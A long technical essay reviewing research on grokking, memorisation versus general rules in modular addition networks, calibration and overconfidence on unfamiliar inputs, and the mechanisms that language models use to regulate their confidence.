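The simulation controls how fast each circuit grows by making its strength the product of two numbers. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so a circuit grows slowly if both start near zero. The rule's circuit had the smaller starting value. It began to grow noticeably only after about 2,500 steps, and then it replaced memorisation.

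They also removed the conditions one at a time. When the rule needed a larger norm than memorisation, the rule's circuit never grew and the held-out loss stayed high. When both circuits learned at the same speed, held-out loss fell along with training loss.

The second condition depends on the amount of data, because the norm needed for memorisation grows with every stored example while the rule's norm does not. At some critical dataset size, memorisation and the rule are equally efficient. Near this size, Varma and colleagues found networks that made a late jump to only partial accuracy (83% in one case), which they call semi-grokking. If every held-out pair had the same g and m, accuracy could only be 0% or 100%, so 83% suggests that memorisation interferes more with some pairs than with others.

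Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup phase to weight decay, which removes memorisation once the rule can fit the training pairs at a lower norm. But accuracy can recover even if memorisation doesn't shrink. In the example with m fixed at 15, the answers become correct as soon as g exceeds 15. This may be how networks generalise without weight decay in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, though that work did not measure the two parts separately in this way.

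### Sudden jumps from gradual changes

In the two-circuit model, gradual changes in g and m can also produce a sudden drop in loss. While memorisation is stronger, the held-out loss is roughly m − g and falls linearly. Once the rule is clearly stronger, the loss falls exponentially, as roughly $e^{-(g-m)}$, provided that memorisation still outweighs the many small contributions from the other classes.

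Researchers often plot these losses on a logarithmic axis, where the fall from 23 nats to 5 covers less than one power of ten and the fall from 0.69 to 0.0000003 covers more than six. A steady transfer of logits from memorisation to the rule therefore looks nearly flat for a long time and then drops sharply. This could be why Nanda and colleagues describe the held-out loss as flat during circuit formation, although under the model it should already be falling.

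Accuracy exaggerates the change further, because it records only whether the correct logit is the largest. A jump in accuracy can even appear in a model that has no separate memorising and generalising parts. In a linear regression, for example, a prediction might count as correct if its error is within a fixed tolerance. If the test errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation that starts at 100 times the tolerance and halves every 1,000 steps, accuracy is 0.8% at the start and only 8% after 3,300 steps, but 67% after 6,600 and 99.7% after 8,200. If the training errors shrink faster, training accuracy rises first, and the curves look like grokking. The jump comes from the tolerance, since the errors keep halving at the same rate throughout.

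In modular addition, though, some evidence for a real change does not depend on accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that the sum of squared weights fell slowly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The weights also became concentrated on a few frequencies much faster during cleanup, and the restricted loss began to fall at a different rate around the time of the jump. The network's internal changes therefore do speed up near the jump, even if accuracy makes them look more abrupt than they are.

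### Removing the memorised part

If memorisation hides the rule, removing the memorisation should reveal the rule's answers. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) tested this in *To Grok or Not to Grok* by training two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 97. They replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones to give the networks wrong answers to memorise.

In the two-circuit model, a corrupted training pair is much like a held-out pair, because the rule supports the true sum while memorisation supports a wrong answer. Without a weight penalty, the networks reached almost 100% accuracy on both the training labels and the held-out pairs. They applied the rule where it worked and overrode it on the corrupted pairs.

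Doshi and colleagues then looked for the hidden units responsible for each. They took the Fourier transform of each unit's weights and calculated the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^4}{\big(\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^2\big)^2},$$

where the $\tilde{u}_j$ are the strengths of the different frequencies. The ratio is high for a unit whose weights follow a single wave and falls to 1/97 if all frequencies are equally strong. In the networks that had learned both the rule and the corrupted labels, the units formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

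Removing units in order of increasing ratio reduced accuracy on the corrupted labels, while accuracy on held-out pairs and correctly labelled training pairs stayed high. Removing them in the reverse order had the opposite effect. So the rule and the memorised labels depended on largely different units. The result is weaker evidence about recovery, because held-out accuracy was already close to 100% before the researchers removed any units.

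Networks trained with weight decay recovered more clearly. They first fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Their training accuracy then dropped from 100% to about 65%, the share of labels that were correct, while held-out accuracy stayed at 100%. They gave the true sums for the corrupted pairs, even though those sums had never appeared as training labels for those pairs. Almost all the units with low ratios had turned into units that followed the rule. Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of hidden units during training, had a similar effect on the answers, but it left the memorising units in place and reduced their influence.

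The networks were trained to minimise squared error, which does not push the memorised logits to grow without limit. This may have made it easier for the rule to prevail on held-out pairs. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, only a tenth of the labels were random, yet a network without weight decay got none of the held-out pairs right. Whether a memorising part hides the rule therefore depends on the network and how it is trained, as well as on how many wrong labels it stores.

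### Features and the final layer

The key frequencies are specific to modular addition, but in *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) use measurements that don't require knowing the rule. They split a network into its final layer, which turns internal features into logits, and everything before it, which produces those features. They call fitting the final layer "readout calibration". "Calibration" here does not refer to whether the network's probabilities match how often it is right.

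To measure feature quality, they group the feature vectors by correct answer, project them onto randomly chosen directions, and find the smallest number of directions at which linear boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A lower number means the features separate the answers more robustly. They apply this measure to addition modulo 113, to combining permutations of five objects, and to a task in which the answer depends on three of 40 binary inputs.

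Chou and colleagues found that features improved gradually throughout training, whereas on a widely held account of grokking they hardly change until held-out accuracy jumps. Between about 20% and 80% of the total improvement on training inputs came before held-out accuracy began to rise. On held-out inputs the share was between 5% and 50%, so in some networks most of the improvement came at or after the jump.

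The final layer behaved differently. Chou and colleagues estimated how well the current features would guide its updates towards the correct labels, separately for training and held-out inputs. The advantage for training inputs was typically largest after training accuracy reached 100% and before held-out accuracy started to rise. It was much smaller in comparable networks that generalised without a delay.

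These results fit the two-circuit model, since features that help on unseen pairs can develop while the final layer is still mainly fitting the training pairs. They extend the finding of Nanda and colleagues to other tasks, but they are less direct evidence, because better-separated features do not show that the network has a complete rule, and the final-layer estimate measures the direction of the layer's updates, not how much loss it adds.

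The same measurements led Chou and colleagues to reject a well-known example of grokking. It uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images and initial weights more than four times their usual size. Held-out accuracy rises late, as it does in modular addition, but the features got worse before the rise. When the researchers fitted a new linear classifier to the features at each stage, its accuracy fell, so the final layer was not hiding an improvement in the features. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, both the decline and the delay disappeared.

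### Losing the rule again

If the balance between the rule and memorisation determines held-out performance, shifting it back towards memorisation should make that performance worse. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had learned to add would return to memorising if it continued training on a dataset well below the critical size. Memorising so few pairs takes a smaller norm than the rule does, so weight decay favours it. Their experiments confirmed that removing some of the training examples, without adding any, was enough to cause this effect, which they call ungrokking.

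Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, describe a similar loss without any change to the data. They trained networks for far longer than usual, and held-out accuracy eventually fell while training accuracy stayed perfect. Their main experiment used the 1,000-image MNIST set-up with large initial weights and no weight decay, so the weight-decay account does not apply. Held-out accuracy peaked after about a million steps and had fallen to around 50% by ten million. They describe this as a collapse to chance, but chance accuracy for ten digits is 10%.

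Their follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), reports that on modular addition, average held-out accuracy fell from 97% after the network had generalised to 68% in the later phase, while training accuracy was 100% in both. The decline also appeared in a small language model trained to combine facts. On MNIST, a little weight decay made the decline much milder.

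Prakash and Martin detect the change from the weights alone. They randomly rearrange the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern but keeps the sizes of the weights. They compare the rearranged matrix's eigenvalues, which measure its strength in different directions, with the range that random matrix theory predicts. Eigenvalues far above this range show that some weights have become unusually large. In the modular addition network, they found no such eigenvalues before the decline and an average of about five per layer during it.

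Removing the directions behind the large eigenvalues either reduced held-out accuracy further or had little effect in most cases. If memorisation had simply overtaken the rule again, removing them should have restored accuracy, as removing the memorising units exposes the rule in the two-circuit model. A simple sum of two circuits therefore does not describe the late networks well. They may have lost part of the rule, or the large weights may now contribute to both the rule and the memorised answers.

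Prakash and Martin also tested the late MNIST network on inputs unlike anything in its training set. When they shuffled the pixels of each image, the network mostly predicted a few classes, especially 5. When they gave it random noise with the same mean and variance as the real images, it classified almost all of it as a 5, with nearly the same confidence each time. Its output seemed to depend on the overall size of the input and not on any shape. Replacing one of the directions they had identified with a random one substantially reduced the bias toward 5 on real test images.

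A network that had learned to give uniform outputs on unfamiliar inputs would have spread its probability over all ten digits. However, a network can assign most inputs to one digit without high confidence. This network learned to output 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and softmax turns such outputs into a probability of only 23% for the favoured digit. At chance accuracy, that would give a cross-entropy loss of 2.36 nats, slightly above the 2.30 for a uniform guess. The test also does not show by itself that the late decline caused the preference for one digit, since a network at its peak accuracy might also assign most random noise to a single digit.

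## When networks do fall back to an average answer

Nanda's explanation concerns networks that get every training example right. He expected the problem to be smaller on ordinary tasks, because a network is unsure about enough training examples to spread its probability across answers by default. Networks also tend towards an average answer on some inputs unlike their training data, even though no training example rewards this. Neither effect helps much on held-out sums, though the reasons differ.

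### One input with two labels

Suppose a training set contains the same input twice, once with the label 7 and once with the label 30. The average loss on the two copies is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q_7 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln q_{30}.$$

The average loss is lowest, at ln 2 = 0.69 nats, when the network gives each label 50%. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of class c is $q_c - p_c$, where $q_c$ is the probability the network gives that class and $p_c$ is the share of copies with that label. If the network gives 99% to 7, the slope for that class is 0.99 - 0.50 = 0.49, so the next update lowers its logit. The updates stop only when the probabilities match the label shares.

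An input labelled sometimes 7 and sometimes 30 teaches the network to divide its probability between those two classes. The other 111 classes never appear as labels for that input, so training keeps pushing their logits down. If interference carried this output over to an unseen input whose correct answer was 12, the loss there could be as high as for any other confident mistake. Training on an ambiguous input favours a uniform output only if all 113 labels occur on it equally often.

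The network must also be unable to resolve conflicting labels by memorising. Random labels on an addition table don't conflict, because each pair keeps a single label throughout training. Photographs rarely conflict either, because a collection seldom contains the same picture with two labels. If 60% of the blurry vehicles in a collection are cars and 40% are trucks, a network that cannot tell the blurry pictures apart does best by predicting 60% car and 40% truck for all of them, with a loss of 0.67 nats on both training and new pictures. A network that recognises each training picture by its incidental details can bring its training loss close to zero, and training then no longer keeps its predictions for new blurry pictures at 60–40.

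### Calibration before and after memorisation

In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) compared training with and without repeated images. They used artificial pictures of cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a set of several million images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10. One vision transformer saw 10,000 images a hundred times each, and another saw a million different images once each. The amount of training was the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of repetition.

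They measured the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid f(x)] - f(x)\,\big|,$$

where f(x) is the predicted probability of one class and y is 1 if the image belongs to it and 0 otherwise. The error is zero if, for example, 70% of the images with a prediction of 70% belong to that class.

With repeated images, the network was well calibrated on test data at batch 608, although it still made many mistakes. By batch 992, most of its predictions had a confidence of 90% or more, and test calibration error had begun to rise while test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, training error was close to zero and test calibration error was close to test error, so the network was almost as confident when wrong as when right. With fresh images, test calibration error stayed at about 0.05 or below over a wide range of error rates.

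Each image in this collection had one definite label, so the hedging did not depend on contradictory labels. The network hedged because it could not yet classify the images. This supports Nanda's qualification for held-out data that resemble the training data, and shows that the benefit disappears once the network can fit its training set.

Carrell and colleagues bound the test calibration error by the sum of the training calibration error and the gap between the two. Across several types of image network, they found that the training calibration error stayed close to zero throughout training, even while training error was high. The gap was never larger than the difference between test error and training error. They claim informally, without a proof, that both findings hold in most natural settings.

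The derivative for logit scale, given earlier, suggests why networks are well calibrated on their training data. If a network is too confident on that data overall, shrinking its logits lowers the training loss. Where a finite scale minimises the loss, the logit of the correct class equals, on average, the value expected under the network's own probabilities. If the network classifies every training example correctly, no finite scale minimises the loss, and the network becomes calibrated on its training data by becoming certain of its correct answers.

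A memorising network on modular addition has zero training error and about 99% test error, so the bound allows any test calibration error up to about 0.99 and rules out almost nothing. A network that gave a uniform output only on unseen pairs would also satisfy it. Carrell and colleagues add that with unlimited training, the test calibration error of a network that can fit its training set approaches its test error, which describes the confident memoriser. However, calibration error barely changes as confidence becomes more extreme. At chance accuracy, raising the top probability from 99% to 99.9999% moves calibration error from 0.98 to 0.99, while the loss doubles from 9.2 to 18.4 nats.

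Later theory gives conditions under which calibration carries over to new data. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that it does for two-class models that behave similarly, in a strong sense, on training and test data. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) bounds the difference in calibration error between training and test data, using a measure of how much a model's results reveal about which examples it trained on. A memorising network meets neither condition because its training and test losses are far apart. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so failing them does not prove that a network will be overconfident.

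### Certainty far from the training data

In those experiments, the training and test images came from the same source. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as inputs move far from the training data in almost any direction.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. In that region, the logit of class k is

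$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. For almost every x, one class has the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$, and its lead over each other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant does not prevent the effect, because a larger α cancels the division.

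The researchers also scaled up images of random noise. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Scaling usually pushes pixel values outside the valid range for images, but after the researchers moved the values back into range, the networks still classified at least 98.7% of the images with more than 95% confidence.

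Rocha, Dutra and colleagues caution against extending the theorem to other activation functions without checking. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), they measured the output of a network that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The output diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other.

Averaging predictions over many plausible settings of the weights limits confidence but does not guarantee a uniform output. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough to keep confidence below 100% far from the data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that this confidence can still be high. As an input moves away from the data, the evidence for a class and the uncertainty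 about that evidence both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant that need not produce a uniform output.

Other designs become flat without any training signal. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, in which each training example $x_l$ contributes

$$\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

to the logit of class k, where $\alpha_{kl}$ is a learned weight and γ sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero and the output approaches uniform.

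Such a network could also memorise the addition table and still do about as well as a uniform guess on held-out pairs. In the 226-number encoding, two pairs that share one number have a squared distance of 2. With γ = 3 and a weight of 15 for each stored answer, a training pair gets a logit of 15 for its own answer, while each stored pair that shares one of its numbers adds only 0.04 to the logit for that stored pair's answer. The held-out loss would be about 4.75 nats, compared with 4.73 for a uniform guess. Whether a network has to be trained to give near-uniform outputs on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on how narrowly its units respond, and ordinary transformer training does not seem to produce units this narrow.

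### Drift towards a constant answer

Without any scaling, image networks are less confident on noise than on their own test images. Hein and colleagues measured the average probability that ordinary networks gave their top class.

| Training data | Test error | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Uniform output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 99.1% | 46.3% | 10% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.53% | 98.0% | 72.0% | 10% |
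| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 94.9% | 82.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 75.1% | 61.4% | 1% |

Confidence falls in every row, but it stays far above the level of a uniform output. On noise images with random labels, the CIFAR-10 network's average loss would be at least 3.6 nats, compared with 2.30 for a uniform guess. The MNIST network made the fewest mistakes and was also the least confident on noise, so a higher error rate on familiar images does not by itself predict lower confidence on unfamiliar ones. This comparison is only rough, because the MNIST network also had a different design.

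*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes the drop in confidence as part of a wider pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would minimise the training loss for a model that could not see the input. Under cross-entropy, this is the frequency of each label in the training set. For modular addition, it would be almost exactly uniform.

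Kang and colleagues tested image and text networks on eight datasets. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs classified sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, CIFAR-10 networks classified corrupted images, and a language model classified Amazon reviews by reviewers who were not in its training data. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Its score is 0.5 if it cannot distinguish them and 1 if it always can. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the constant answer. This trend held fairly consistently across datasets and three loss functions.

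The constant that a network falls back to depends on the loss. In one task, a network predicted the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming any particular class earns (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining has the highest reward under the best constant prediction. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network's predictions approached these values and it abstained more often.

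Networks trained to predict a number and its variance gave a larger variance on less familiar inputs. This rules out the explanation that unfamiliar inputs make every output smaller.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each weight matrix in the later layers responds mainly to a few directions, and the features of training inputs tend to lie along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from terms that do not depend on the input, such as biases. When the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero, these terms alone produced an output close to the best constant answer.

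Like the hand-built network, this mechanism produces a cautious output without any part that detects new inputs.

Kang and colleagues' measure of distance understates the loss, though. When the constant is uniform, their measure is the divergence from q to u, which has an upper limit, but the divergence from u to q determines the excess loss. Suppose a network with ten classes is uniform on half of the unfamiliar inputs and 99.9999% certain on the other half. Its distance is half the maximum, but its loss is about 6 nats above chance if its certain answers are no more accurate than chance.

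However, on images deliberately altered to fool an MNIST classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The same happened when a network that estimated people's ages received faces with impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. An input that is unfamiliar overall can still strongly activate a feature that the network uses.

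### Later evidence on the drift

Some later work supports the idea that features shrink. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two final features so that the researchers could plot them. Features for house-number images clustered near the origin, and the same tendency appeared in networks trained with plain cross-entropy.

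*COSTARR*, by Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), starts from the related idea that image classifiers detect novel inputs by the absence of familiar features. Its experiments suggest this is incomplete. Small weights in the last layer suppress features that don't help separate the known classes, but some of those features help identify unknown ones. Detection improved when the researchers used the features from both before and after this suppression, so a weak final signal leaves out some of what the network computes about an unfamiliar input.

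*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) studies networks in the last stage of training, when the features of each class have gathered around a single point. It defines a group of inputs as unfamiliar by its relation to those points, and proves that the average output over such a group is uniform. That average can be uniform even if each individual output is confident, for example if the guesses are spread evenly over the 113 sums. A second result, more relevant to individual inputs, predicts that with weight decay, the features of an unfamiliar class approach zero.

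A constant answer need not be an average one either. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses transformers that read labelled examples and then make predictions about the rows of a table. Under its assumptions, all queries far enough from the training data receive the same prediction, but that prediction need not be uniform. The paper treats this result as the limit of a trend, not as a description of any experiment. Prakash and Martin's late MNIST network classified almost all random noise as a 5, a nearly constant answer that did not match the label frequencies.

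### Strong signals and weak signals

Hein's theorem and Kang's drift describe opposite changes to the same calculation. If h is the vector of features that reaches the last layer, W its weights and b its biases, the logits are

$$z = Wh + b.$$

As h shrinks towards zero, the logits approach b, whereas if h grows without changing direction, Wh dominates and the output approaches certainty. The table shows a network with ten classes and no biases that normally gives its top class a logit of 5 and the others 0. The losses assume the top class is right no more often than chance.

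| Strength of the features | Probability of the top class | Average loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 94% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 99.96% | 9.00 |

In this simple model, the 82.5% confidence that Hein and colleagues measured on noise corresponds to features at about 75% of their normal strength. The features were weaker, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but not weak enough to bring the loss near chance.

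The networks in Kang and colleagues' theory show both effects. They have ReLU units and no biases in the hidden layers, so doubling the input doubles the features in every layer. Kang and colleagues limit inputs to a length of at most 1 to avoid the growth in confidence this would cause. Each layer has a single preferred direction, and within that limit, the features nearly vanish if they leave it in any layer. Making a familiar image ten times brighter preserves its direction, but replacing it with a blurred or unrelated image may change it.

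### Held-out sums have familiar parts

A held-out pair in modular addition differs from both cases. Its numbers are no larger than those in training, and each appears in dozens of training pairs. The transformer represents the held-out pair with the same vectors it uses for those pairs, so only the combination is new.

Familiarity with the separate numbers is not enough to distinguish training pairs from held-out ones. Suppose (a, b) and (c, d) are in the training set but (a, d) and (c, b) are not. If a network scores familiarity by adding one value for the first number and one for the second, the two training pairs have the same combined score as the two held-out pairs, because both totals contain the same four values. The network therefore cannot score both training pairs above both held-out ones. To do so, it needs units that respond to combinations of numbers, such as the threshold units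 in the hand-built network.

*Can the Parts Fool the Test?* (2026) uses cycles of this kind to study mismatched pairs in image data, where each part is plausible by itself. In its main experiment, performance dropped modestly but consistently and did not collapse to chance. Networks can therefore detect some wrong combinations, at least when the parts carry information about what belongs together. In a random split of the addition table, the parts carry no such information, because the training pairs were chosen at random.

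For the same reason, held-out sums would score about 0.5 on Kang and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity, the lowest possible value. Their plots include ordinary held-out data at the low end of the scale, where the outputs were generally furthest from the constant answer. Their result therefore does not predict a flat output on held-out sums, and it is consistent with the high loss that Nanda describes. Comparing the strength of the hidden features on training and held-out pairs during memorisation would test this directly.

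Even if the signal did fade, the transformer might not fall back to a uniform answer. Nanda said on AXRP that his team had simplified the network by removing its biases, but it still has a constant input, the equals sign. Without its attention heads, the finished network gave every pair the same answer, with the loss of 24.3 nats mentioned earlier. Removing the heads differs somewhat from Kang and colleagues' test, because it also removes any constant signal they supply. But it shows that the part of a network that doesn't respond to its input can produce very confident answers, presumably because training only adjusts that part together with the rest.

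## How language models learn, and fail, to spread their probability

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. Nanda was probably thinking of tasks like text prediction when he said that ordinary tasks teach a network to hedge. Most next words are uncertain, so a model that always puts nearly all its probability on one token has a high training loss. Developers have also usually trained language models on each piece of text only once, which further discourages overconfidence.

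### One pass over fresh text

The modular addition network trains on the same 3,830 pairs in every epoch, so its training loss soon measures only how well it has stored them. A language model on its first pass through a collection has not yet trained on the next batch, so its training loss on that batch is in effect a held-out loss. If it gives 99% to a wrong word, the loss is high and the next update lowers its confidence. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) notes that developers rarely train for more than one epoch, and that the gap between training and held-out performance matters less when they train for only one. The image networks that stayed well calibrated on fresh pictures fit the same pattern.

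Some uncertainty also remains after training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained models on up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated their held-out loss to unlimited data. The estimates ranged from 1.89 to 1.96 nats per token, which would be the entropy of the text if the training methods were the best possible. A loss of 1.9 nats corresponds to a uniform choice among about seven tokens. The extrapolation is noisy, but it suggests that even an ideal model would often divide its probability among several tokens.

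Two baselines help in judging a language model's loss. A uniform guess over the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a loss of ln 50,257 = 10.8 nats. A model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency has a loss of about 7.6 nats, assuming that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i, a rough rule known as Zipf's law. A language model can therefore be badly overconfident and still have a much lower loss than a uniform guess.

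### Lowering confidence after normalisation

In the image networks of Kang and colleagues, weak features led to a cautious output. Language models cannot become cautious in quite this way, because they rescale the hidden state, the vector of features from which the logits come, just before the output matrix. In GPT-2 this step, called LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Halving every entry also halves the mean and the standard deviation, so the result stays the same.

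*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a way around this. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix turns a 768-dimensional hidden state into 50,257 logits. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it responds to different directions in the hidden state. They drop almost to zero from about the 755th onwards, so the matrix almost completely ignores about a dozen directions.

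Let u be the part of the hidden state that the output matrix W reads and n the part in the directions it ignores. Leaving aside the subtraction of the mean and any constant terms, the logits are proportional to

$$\frac{W u}{\sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}.$$

A larger n increases the denominator but leaves Wu unchanged, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. The ranking of the tokens stays the same while the probability spreads out. In the table, one of the 50,257 tokens starts with a logit of 15 and all the others have a logit of 0.

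| Length of n relative to u | Top logit | Probability of the top token | Loss if it is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 98.5% | 0.02 | 15.0 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 76% | 0.27 | 12.3 |
| 1.33 | 9 | 14% | 1.97 | 11.0 |

Going from the first row to the second raises the loss by 0.25 nats when the top token is right and lowers it by 2.75 nats when it is wrong. This lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time.

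Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer with large output weights but little direct influence on any logit, and called them entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Weight decay penalises large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues inferred that these neurons must lower the loss indirectly. In GPT-2 Small, they found that the neurons write almost entirely in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

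To test how much of a neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm's rescaling, they fixed the neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the loss on each token changed. They then repeated the measurement with LayerNorm's divisor frozen, which blocks that path. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The rescaling accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

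The researchers tested the mechanism on real text by stopping one neuron in GPT-2 Small from activating above its average. The loss fell slightly where the model's prediction was right, but rose much more where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting spike in the loss.

The same neuron had its largest reported effect on repeated text. The researchers gave the model 100 tokens from a web page twice in a row. On the second copy, the model could use the first copy to predict each token, and its confidence rose. Keeping the neuron's activation low during the second copy reduced output entropy by up to 70%. When the researchers disabled three attention heads that detect and continue repeated sequences, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level during the first copy.

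Training on text penalises overconfidence here. A repeated phrase usually continues as it did before, but when it doesn't, a model that is certain of the repetition has a very high loss. This example also shows a limit of entropy neurons as an answer to Nanda's problem. This neuron responded to repetition, which is a familiar pattern, but a model also has to detect unfamiliar inputs in order to lower its confidence on them.

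### Falling back to word frequencies

Shrinking all the logits moves the output towards a uniform distribution, which is a poor guess for text. Stolfo and colleagues examined Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, and found that its less confident outputs tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies.

They also found neurons that control this distance directly, by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. On average, the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so one of these neurons brings the output closer to the token frequencies by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones.

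Predicting each token at its overall frequency is the text equivalent of the constant answer that Kang and colleagues observed in other networks. Unlike the constant answer for modular addition, these frequencies are far from uniform. If they follow Zipf's law, predicting them gives a loss about 3 nats lower than a uniform guess. Training on ordinary text would not reward a model for giving a rare technical term the same probability as "the".

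### Recognising unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found something closer to the computation that Nanda, a co-author, had described in his interview. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

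They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. They compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names. The directions that separated the two groups best were in the middle layers, and some worked for all four types of entity. One direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", an invented player called Wilson Brown and the false film title "20 Angry Men" (the real title is "12 Angry Men").

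"Wilson" and "Brown" are both common names, so only their combination is unfamiliar, as with the two numbers in a held-out sum. In the Gemma models, early attention heads combine the tokens of a name at its last token, so later layers can respond to the whole name.

The next experiments used the chat versions of the models, which their developers had trained to decline some questions. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" direction to the hidden state made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Changing the weights so the model could no longer write to that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model then made up facts about Wilson Brown.

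The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so these results show more about what the directions can do than about what they normally do. The experiment with altered weights is better evidence of their normal role because it only removes something. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results.

Google had trained the autoencoders on the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. The signal for unfamiliar names therefore came from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and later training apparently connected it to refusals. Pretraining could produce such a signal because text contains many obscure names, and a model has a lower loss if it is confident about the people whose facts it can recall and cautious about the others. Caution does not lower the modular addition network's training loss in this way.

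Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals but did not measure how the model spread its probability over possible answers. A refusal may be a confident output, with nearly all the probability on a stock opening such as "Unfortunately", so a detector can prevent wrong answers without producing a flat distribution.

### Confident answers about unseen people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, a transformer with 44 million parameters, in conditions much closer to those of the memorising classifier. They invented 64,000 people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major, an employer and a current location. The model learned from short biographies of these people, which varied in wording and in the order of the facts, so it could not learn one text by heart. It saw each person about 32 times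 during training.

The researchers measured the loss on the tokens that state the facts and compared it with a baseline, the loss of a model that has learned which values are possible but nothing about any individual. Such a model would give equal probability to each of 800 cities when predicting a birthplace, and to each of 100 majors when predicting a field of study. Averaged over the six facts, the loss of this uniform guess is about 6.8 nats.

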